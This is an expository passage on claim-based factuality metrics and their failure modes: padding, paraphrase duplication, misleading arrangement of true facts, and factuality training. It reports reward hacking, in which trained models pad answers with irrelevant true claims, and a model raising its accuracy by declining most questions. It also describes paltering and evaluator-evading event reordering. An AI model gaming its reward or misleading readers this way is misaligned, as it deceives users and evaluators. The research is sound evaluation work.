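On LongFact, where the reference averaged 7.4 facts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2, or about 60 and 38 claims per response. Gemini's extra claims added almost nothing that the reference contained. Its coverage was less than two points higher, a difference of little more than a tenth of a fact per response, and its precision was ten points lower.

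The other results don't show this apparent trade-off between length and precision. On biographies, Gemini had the highest precision and coverage of the six models, with a ρ of 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about as much (ρ = 3.2), but its precision and coverage were roughly half as high. On LongForm, Gemini wrote by far the most, yet three models that wrote less had lower precision. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer responses are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

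The ratio also depends on how much the reference contains, so a model can seem more verbose just because the evaluator retrieved less. Gemini's ρ on LongFact was more than twice its ρ on biographies, partly because the LongFact references were shorter.

### What the extra claims may be

When an answer makes more claims than the reference, the extra claims can be useful. A chatbot might correctly add a phone number or a deadline that the reference writer left out. To find out, an evaluator has to check the extra claims against a broader source, such as the full gov.uk page, and judge whether they help answer the question.

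A high claim count can also come from repetition, either in the text itself or only in the list of claims. Wan and colleagues examined the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about kinds of knowledge and counted 39 problem cases, many of them overlapping claims. "A posteriori knowledge relies on empirical evidence" appeared once on its own and once with "for justification" added. Some of the repetition was in the answer, which returned to the same point in later sentences, but much of it came from the splitter. Merging claims that entail each other would remove both kinds from the count. Comparing word counts as well would help to tell them apart, because the splitter can't change the length of the text.

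Other extra claims are true but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the number of supported claims in an untrained Llama 3.1 8B's answers to general questions fell from 19.9 to 15.9 per response. The filter probably removed too many, because only 55% of the claims it removed were judged irrelevant in a manual check.

Even an accurate surplus is a net figure, because omissions reduce it. The chatbot's answer about parking permits had four more claims than the council's page. Finer or overlapping splits added four claims and new details added three, while omissions removed three. An answer could replace every fact in the reference with a different one and still have a ΔK of zero.

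## Can a text score well by padding, and what happens when models are trained on the score?

Adding any supported claim to a text that contains errors raises its factual precision, even if the claim is uninformative. If the source supports S of a text's T claims, adding m more supported claims changes the score from S/T to (S + m)/(T + m). For example, a biography with five supported claims out of ten scores 50%. Adding 15 supported claims raises the score to 20 out of 25, or 80%, though all five errors remain.

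A writer can easily find safe claims by rewording a fact that is almost certainly right, or by stating things that are true of anyone, such as that the subject has a name. FActScore's length penalty doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes short lists of claims and padding makes the list longer. F1@K rewards padding twice, through precision and recall, until the text reaches K supported claims.

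### Scoring 80% with almost no information

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to pad. They wrote a few padded texts by hand and had Mistral 7B, a small open model, produce many more like them. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. One set of texts states the obvious, as in "Song Kang won't live forever". The other repeats an easy fact, for example by saying that Adil Rami plays football, is a professional footballer and has a career in football.

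The table shows the average precision of the resulting biographies, in percent, and the scores after applying Core, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
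| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing real biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

Padding can also hide errors in an otherwise normal text. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the padding models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals. They never did when Core was used.

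### How Core selects claims

Core works between the splitting and checking steps. It selects the most informative set of claims in which no claim entails another, and only these claims go to the verifier. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the claim's weight. Core solves

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

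A further constraint guards against splitters that invent claims by requiring that at least a fraction p of the selected claims follow from their source sentences. The evaluator sets p.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only things that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues list nine such statements, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". They call them bleached claims. For a claim c and bleached claims h, the weight is

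w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h),

where a model trained to estimate the probability of one statement given another supplies P. A claim that is certain for any person has a weight of zero. Core then subtracts a small constant, which makes the weight negative, so the claim drops out.

Suppose a text about Adil Rami makes the five claims below, and only the birthplace is wrong. The probabilities are invented.

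| Claim | P | Weight | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He exists | 1 | 0 | No |
| He is an athlete | 0.05 | 3.0 | No |
| He is a footballer | 0.02 | 3.9 | No |
| He is a professional footballer | 0.01 | 4.6 | Yes |
| He was born in Paris | 0.002 | 6.2 | Yes |

The ordinary score is four out of five, or 80%. Core keeps only one of the three claims about football, because the more specific ones entail the others, so the score falls to one out of two, or 50%.

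Surprisal weights also affect how finely the text is split. Jiang and colleagues apply Core to nested claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, similar to those described earlier. Core could keep any one of them if the weights were equal, but surprisal weights make it keep the longest, which gives his role, the mission and the year. This stops the repeated claims from padding the score, but a wrong year now makes the entire claim false, so the text loses the partial credit that splitting would have given it for the correct role.

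### What Core leaves open

Removing duplicates alone doesn't lower the score of a text that repeats a single true fact, since one supported claim out of one is still 100%. The drop to 21.9% for repetitive biographies must therefore have other causes. The training examples also encouraged the models to list alternatives for facts they were unsure of, and many of these would be false. When a fact is repeated, Core gives priority to the most surprising version, which is often the one most likely to contain a mistake. One training example states in 20 ways that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian, and one of them calls her "an Indian guy". A perfect Core-adjusted score could rest on one claim, so the score should be reported with the number of claims that remain.

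Core also relies on entailment models to find duplicates, recognise obvious claims and check claims against their sentences. Jiang and colleagues tried three such models and found correlations of at least 0.98 between the resulting scores. However, they tested ordinary biographies, and a missed entailment matters most in padded ones, because two paraphrases both count if the model fails to recognise them as equivalent.

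The adjustment can also lower scores for answers that aren't padded. On medical questions, the score for ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, although the score for padded answers fell much further, to below 5%. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the adjusted scores with human judgments, so it is unclear which of the two scores for ordinary answers is more accurate.

### One wrong answer among many correct details

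Equal weighting is also a problem for texts that nobody has padded. If a chatbot is asked how many planets the solar system has, it might say "nine" and then correctly describe eight of them. The answer is wrong, but it counts as only one claim among many, so the response can still score well.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little such errors affect the score in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in response to each of 6,733 queries and make two altered copies. One copy leaves out the most important information and the other gets it wrong. For example, the second copy of a paragraph about the Apache leader Geronimo calls him a leader of the Sioux and changes nothing else.

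Their alternative score, Vital precision, counts only essential claims. Before any fact-checking, GPT-4o labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" according to how directly it addresses the query, whether or not it is true. Then

Vital precision = (number of vital claims that the source supports) / (number of vital claims).

| Queries and score | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
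|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single answer, Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended, FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended, Vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

For questions with a single answer, a wrong key fact lowers FActScore by 6 points and Vital precision by 24. Most of this difference comes from the number of claims each metric counts. The altered answers contain about 22 claims, so one error lowers FActScore by roughly 4.5 points. Only 4.6 of those claims are vital on average, so one error among them lowers Vital precision by about 22 points.

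Vital precision is much less useful for biographies and other open-ended texts, where no single fact is the answer. GPT-4o labelled 39% of the claims in those texts as vital, and the score fell by only 7 points. Both scores assess only the claims a text makes, so neither detects a missing key fact. A recall version, which checks whether a text includes the vital facts from source documents, fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the answer to a single-answer question was missing.

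Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging an answer if any of its vital claims lacked support. This caught 89.5% of the wrong answers to single-answer questions, but it also flagged 45.0% of the unaltered answers, some of which may contain real errors. The test favours the method somewhat, because GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and decided which claims were vital.

Importance labels reduce the benefit of stating the obvious, since "X is a song" doesn't count as vital when the question is who wrote it. But a text that states the same correct vital fact five times can still gain credit each time.

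### From score to reward

Padding matters more when a model is trained on the score, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used FActScore this way. Its method, FactTune, has a model write ten biographies of each person, scores them all and compares them in pairs. It then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring biography in each pair and less likely to write the other.

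With Llama-2 7B, precision on biographies of people not used in training rose from 70.1% to 89.5%. Supported claims increased from 12.2 to 17.1 per biography, and unsupported ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. In a separate check on biographies by the older Llama-1, human raters put accuracy at 58.2% before training with FActScore and 84.6% after, while FActScore gave 66.9% and 92.1%. The similar gains are good evidence that the model did not simply learn to write false claims that the verifier accepts. They don't rule out padding, because the raters also divided errors by the total number of facts.

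*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a training method meant to make a general-purpose assistant more accurate without making it less helpful. Rewarding only helpfulness made Llama-2 70B write longer biographies with more errors, while rewarding only accuracy made it worse at following instructions. FLAME uses both rewards but applies the accuracy reward only to requests that need factual answers. Compared with standard training, it raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9, and on general instructions a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time.

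FLAME also trains the model on its own writing where facts matter, because training on more accurate text from elsewhere can make the model less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to prefer biographies written using a search tool over its own. The search-assisted biographies scored 55.4, but the model's score fell from 39.1 to 23.5 after this training. They attribute the drop to the model learning to make claims about facts it hadn't learned.

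*Learning to Reason for Factuality* applies claim scores to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It scores new answers throughout training, which required speeding up VeriScore from two minutes per answer to under five seconds. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB,

where B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful.

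The relevance term was necessary because early versions went off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the paper's results for combinations of the three terms, averaged over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

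| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that led to the highest precision also produced the answers the judge rated lowest. The extra claims were often true but general, and had little to do with the question. The main model therefore uses both precision and relevance, and the main result is a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims.

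Even this reward can favour padding in principle. An answer with ten supported claims out of 20 gets 10/21, or 0.48, from the first term. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises that to 30/41, or 0.73. The gain of about 0.26 is larger than the relevance bonus, which is at most 0.1.

Later designs add further safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts for each question and penalises excessive length. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding each accurate sentence of a model's reasoning led to correct steps that added no information. It therefore compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalises those that add too little, which resembles Core's treatment of duplicates.

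### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first repeated each experiment in its original setting, as far as the available code and data allowed. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

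| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, answers preferred to standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactGRPO, gain in precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactAlign, gain in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FAITH, average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FactAlign's released model did beat its base model by 2.7 points. The retrained version lacked the general-purpose data that FactAlign mixes into training, and the original paper had also found no gain without those data.

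KnowRL's released model reproduced its published improvement on short questions, but it did so by declining to answer almost all of them. The accuracy measure excludes refusals, as FActScore does, and it rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Over the same 500 questions, the share the model declined to answer rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues then compared the methods directly by training Llama-3.1-8B with each and scoring the long answers with VeriScore. They calculated precision with all claims and again after removing irrelevant ones. The figures are percentages, except for the number of claims.

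| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, filtered | General questions, all claims | General questions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
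| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

No method made the model significantly more factual overall. Two individual measures improved significantly, both on biographies after filtering. FAITH's precision rose because training on short quiz answers led the model to answer in about three words, and FactGRPO's F1@K rose by 0.017. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

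#### Padding in the trained models

Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that answered at length. These drops are upper limits, because the filter also removed many relevant claims.

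Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. They show that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims, which gives the model an incentive to pad. The evidence that training made the problem worse is weaker. Their counts imply 1.1 irrelevant supported claims per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. On general questions, the figures were 4.4 and 4.0. The Suarez answer also came from a first training run that left out the relevance term by mistake, although a second run with the full reward had very similar scores.

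#### How the measurements affect the result

Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but significantly above it with Wikipedia, so the finding of no improvement depends partly on the source of evidence.

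FactGRPO's one significant gain, in F1@K, also depended on the choice of K. Adding the method's second run to the pool of models would have raised K from 20 to 23, and the gain would have disappeared. On the short questions, replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, though the large losses for FAITH and FactGRPO remained.

#### Limits of the reproductions

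The team trained each method only once in the shared comparison, so chance differences between runs could hide or exaggerate small effects. They also used less training than the original papers and updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, so its small gain is weak evidence against the published method, which might have improved much more with full training.

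Other changes may have put individual methods at a disadvantage. The reproduction of FAITH omitted its final retrieval stage. In the shared comparison, the model trained with FLAME learned partly from text by Llama-2 70B, even though the method depends on training a model on its own writing. The separate reproduction with Llama-2 70B is a fairer test because it retrained the full model. It reproduced about half of the published gain in accuracy but did not confirm the claim that helpfulness stays the same. The team still had to replace reward models that the original researchers hadn't released and use a newer judge.

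## Can a text mislead when every claim in it is supported?

FActScore assumes that a text is as accurate as its claims are on average. The formula uses only the verdict on each claim, not how the claims relate to each other, so rearranging the sentences doesn't change the score as long as the splitter extracts the same claims.

Suppose a hospital's board dismissed its director, Holt, for fraud in 2019 and appointed Berg. Waiting times had begun to fall in 2018, and both directors published the accounts every year. Each text below splits into claims that are all true, but the text as a whole suggests something false.

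| What the list loses | Text | Claims | False impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who a pronoun refers to | Berg replaced Holt. She had committed fraud. | Berg replaced Holt; Holt had committed fraud | Berg committed fraud |
| Order | Berg took over. Waiting times began to fall. | Berg took over; waiting times began to fall | The fall began after Berg arrived |
| Cause | Waiting times fell because the board dismissed Holt. | Waiting times fell; the board dismissed Holt | The dismissal shortened waiting times |
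| Contrast | Unlike Holt, Berg published the accounts. | Berg published the accounts | Holt did not publish them |

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes three things: whether each fragment is true, how well the fragments together support a conclusion, and whether the reader accepts that conclusion. FActScore measures only the first.

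### Omission and emphasis

An omission can change what the rest of a text seems to mean. The earlier example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I, ends with her half-brother Edward VI becoming king in 1547 and Mary living with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. The text omits how she regained her place in the line of succession, so a reader could easily conclude that she was still excluded when Edward came to the throne. In fact, an act of Parliament had restored her while her father was alive.

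Min and colleagues use this example to show that precision and recall are often hard to separate. A coverage measure would detect the omission if its reference text mentioned the restoration. Min and colleagues also warn that FActScore may not suit nuanced human writing that deceives deliberately or by implication.

Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks.

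A text can also mislead without omitting anything. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. Each model summarised the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once for an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. The test covered 160 invented scenarios and 12 model configurations.

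The summaries written for an institution still contained 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, so a coverage check would find almost nothing wrong. But the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 configurations. The wording also shifted towards the institution's goal in all 12. For example, calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small, and a splitter would probably drop the word "just". A small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the wording, so the size of that shift is less certain than the change in order, which is easier to measure.

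### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied biographies that combine true facts about different people with the same name. They collected 500 shared names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages per name and asked for a biography based only on those passages.

A text can mislead even when every claim in it is supported, if it combines facts about different people with the same name. Llama-2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The biography therefore describes a nonexistent man who died at about 34, yet its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim separately. A biography of the explorer John Hemming also scores 100%, although it gives him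 the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

These scores use all of Wikipedia as the knowledge source, which FActScore's definition allows. Min and colleagues' software is stricter because it searches only one person's page. It would reject many of the borrowed facts, but the evaluator has to know in advance which Dick Hanley the biography is about. It would also wrongly reject half of a text that clearly describes two men in turn.

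Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims by the person they appear to describe. Two claims belong in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they are about the same individual. The evaluator matches each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best, then checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If claim group i has the matching page Cᵢ, the score is

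D-FActScore = (sum over groups of the number of claims in group i that Cᵢ supports) / (total number of claims).

Suppose a biography takes six claims from the swimmer's page and four from the footballer's. If it reads as the life of one man, all ten claims form a single group. The swimmer's page supports six of them, so the score is 60%. If the text makes clear that there are two men, the claims form two groups and the score is 100%. D-FActScore therefore depends on both the facts and how the text presents them.

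Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models under both measures.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would notice | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

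These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the test deliberately used shared names and mixed passages, so the results don't show how often ordinary biographies merge people. The automatic version of D-FActScore, which uses GPT-3.5 to group the claims, misses part of the problem. For Llama, it found a gap of 9 points between the two scores, while the annotators found a gap of 16.

Grouping by person doesn't help with other false connections. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

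### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether evaluators notice when a text tells true events in the wrong order. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence and Amy seems to be at fault.

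The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, along with the original texts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, which a program then shuffled. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones. Annotators checked 200 of these texts and judged that, at each difficulty level, at least 98% kept the original events intact and at least 96% changed the overall meaning.

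The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are reversed. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of ten has 45. The easiest texts reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, or 36 to 40 out of 45. The hardest texts reverse 5% to 15%, or three to six.

The table shows how well several evaluators could tell the true summaries from the deceptive ones. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that an evaluator gives a true summary a higher score than a deceptive one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

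| Evaluator | What it checks | Easiest texts | Hardest texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claims | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Claims and event order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance, as expected from a method that ignores order. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, did better when it judged the whole text, so a weak model doesn't explain the result.

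DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It divides claims into events, whose order matters, and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't. A language model checks all the claims, then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the generated text. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders. If E is the share of events that the source supports, D the share of descriptions it supports, O the order score and α the share of all claims that are events, then

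DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D.

If a text contains ten events and five descriptions, all supported, FActScore gives it 100% whatever order the events are in. DoveScore gives it 0.47 if 36 of the 45 pairs of events are reversed (O = 0.2) and 0.96 if only three are (O = 0.93). The formula gives every pair the same weight, so a reversal that shifts the blame from Mike to Amy lowers the score no more than one that changes nothing important. This equal weighting probably contributes to DoveScore's weak result on the hardest texts, where it did slightly worse than the two whole-text judges.

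DoveScore's average is almost 15 points higher than FActScore's but only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini's when that model reads the whole text. Zheng and colleagues ran both claim-based methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer one might sort events more accurately. The deceptive texts were also machine-made. Later research suggests that arrangement can deceive models as well as evade evaluators. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), language models drew false causal conclusions from true fragments chosen and ordered to mislead.

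### GAMUT: describing what a good answer needs

D-FActScore and DoveScore each add one kind of relation to a list of claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a structured description of a good answer. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question's description lists what the answer should contain, drawing on five types of target. Fixed rules turn these targets into simple checks for a language model to judge.

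| Target | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of the dish | One for the fact |
| Strict list | Its core ingredients, all required | One for each item |
| Flexible list | Other dishes that use an ingredient | "At least two of the following", with extra credit for more |
| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One for each step and at least one for the order |
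| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One for the related thing and one for each aspect of the comparison |

A list or process can also include a broader insight, for example that a dish made with various meats nearly always uses red meat.

The flexible list solves a problem that ordinary coverage measures have with open-ended questions. If seven dishes would be acceptable, two answers that name different pairs both meet the minimum. Naming more dishes from the list earns extra credit, but naming a dish outside it doesn't affect the score. An answer could therefore include a made-up dish without losing points, unless it contradicts one of the checks.

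The order check passes if the steps the answer mentions are in the right sequence, even if other steps are missing. If this rule is taken literally, an answer with only one step would pass, though it would fail the separate checks for the other steps. A single reversal fails the whole order check, whereas in DoveScore it might change one pair out of 45.

The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, omits the content or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these verdicts, the score is

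(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer with six checks met, two partly met, one missing and one contradicted scores 5/11, or 0.45. If it had left out the contradicted point, it would score 7/10, or 0.70. GAMUT calculates this score separately for essential content, valuable content and background, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.6%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the object. When the question named it and left out the image, the three models scored 73.7%, 59.9% and 58.5%. In the original test, even Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted the content of 29.2% of the checks and contradicted only 4.1%.

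Gemini's lead calls for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and the descriptions of good answers, which people then revised. The drafts may favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Chen and colleagues got the same ranking when they repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers as a judge, but both judges used the same checks, so the checks themselves could still be biased.

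Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need something beyond isolated facts, and conclude that a flat list would misrepresent them. That figure overstates how often relations between facts matter, because it includes strict lists, which can be checked item by item like an ordinary list of claims, and flexible lists, which concern how many facts are enough. Flexible lists appear in 86% of the questions, while only 17% include a process and 6% a relationship. The paper breaks its scores down by importance, not by type of target, so the results don't show how often models got an order or a comparison wrong.

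GAMUT can detect a misleading order only if its designers included that sequence in the description. This works for a recipe, where the right steps are known in advance. A newly generated story about Amy and Mike would need a new description.

### Can relations be written as claims?

One reply to all these examples is that a relation is also a fact, so the splitter should write it down as a claim. The splitter can list "Waiting times fell because the board dismissed Holt", and a verifier with a record of the dates should reject it. Several methods already do this. VeriFact repairs claims that have lost a condition or a cause, and Niwa and colleagues built their Japanese benchmark with a prompt that restores missing links of time, cause and comparison.

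*ElementCheck* preserves the relations in a sentence by splitting less. It builds a graph of the people and things in the sentence and the links between them, including links of time and cause. If the graph is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context.

These methods work well for relations that the text states, usually with a word such as "because", "before" or "unlike". Adding names to claims can also make clear what many pronouns refer to. Relations that the text only implies are harder to capture. "Berg took over. Waiting times began to fall" contains no connecting word, and *ElementCheck* would check the two sentences separately. A splitter could add the claim that waiting times began to fall after Berg took over, since most readers would infer it.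 However, Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding claims that aren't supported by the sentence they came from, and neither sentence supports this one on its own. Emphasis is even harder to capture, because a text with six sentences on benefits and one on risks doesn't state that the benefits are greater.

Even when the splitter extracts the false relation as a claim, averaging may hide the error. A text with 30 true claims and one false causal claim scores 97%. Adding a claim about the order of every pair of events would hide an error even more. Thirty events form 435 pairs, which would bring the total to 465 claims, so a text with one pair in the wrong order would have 464 true claims and score 99.8%.

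The number of possible relations also grows much faster than the number of claims:

| Claims | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | about 1.1 billion |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Each pair allows two possible causal claims, since either fact could be presented as the cause of the other. Larger groups also matter because a false impression can depend on several facts together. For example, a biography might mention a politician's loan, a vote and a holiday in a way that suggests a bribe.

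Order is the easiest relation to check because, unlike cause or contrast, it carries over from one pair of events to the next. If the first event came before the second and the second before the third, the first also came before the third. An evaluator can therefore confirm the order of 30 events by comparing the 29 neighbouring pairs instead of all 435 possible pairs.

Most of the possible relations between claims would never occur to a reader, so an evaluator needs to check only those the text suggests. To find them, a person or model has to read the claims together, in their original order and wording, and different readers may draw different conclusions.

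## Is judging claim by claim better than judging the whole text?

An evaluator can also give a model the whole text and the evidence and ask for one verdict. Splitting the text into claims makes each judgement simpler, shows which claims are wrong and gives credit for the ones that are right. But it usually takes more computation, and the splitter can drop a condition or make a name ambiguous, so that the verifier judges something the text didn't say.

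Most studies that compare the two approaches use claims to reach a single verdict on the text, whereas FActScore reports the share of claims that are supported. Often the text passes only if every claim does, and mistakes build up under this rule. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a text with four claims, all supported, fails 19% of the time, and one with 30 fails 79% of the time. In both cases, the measured share of supported claims would be only 5 points too low on average. Splitting can therefore produce bad verdicts on whole texts and still produce a reasonable FActScore.

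### Simpler judgements against added errors

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which falls as k rises. Without splitting, accuracy is

A(k₀) × (1 − e),

where k₀ is the complexity of the whole text and e is the chance that poor search results spoil the verdict. With splitting, it is

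A(k₁) × (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂),

where k₁ is the lower complexity of the claims, E₁ is the error from splitting, and E₂ is the search error accumulated over all the claims.

Suppose e is 5%, E₁ is 5% and E₂ is 10%. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 80% before these errors are counted, its final accuracy rises from 57% to 68%. For a strong verifier that improves only from 85% to 90%, final accuracy falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the model is a possible explanation of their results but can't be used to predict whether splitting will help in a new case.

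The error from splitting can be small. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, checked 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120. Bouchard and colleagues found only one distorted claim in 410. But a less careful splitter can cause much larger errors, as the next results show.

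### Weak and strong verifiers

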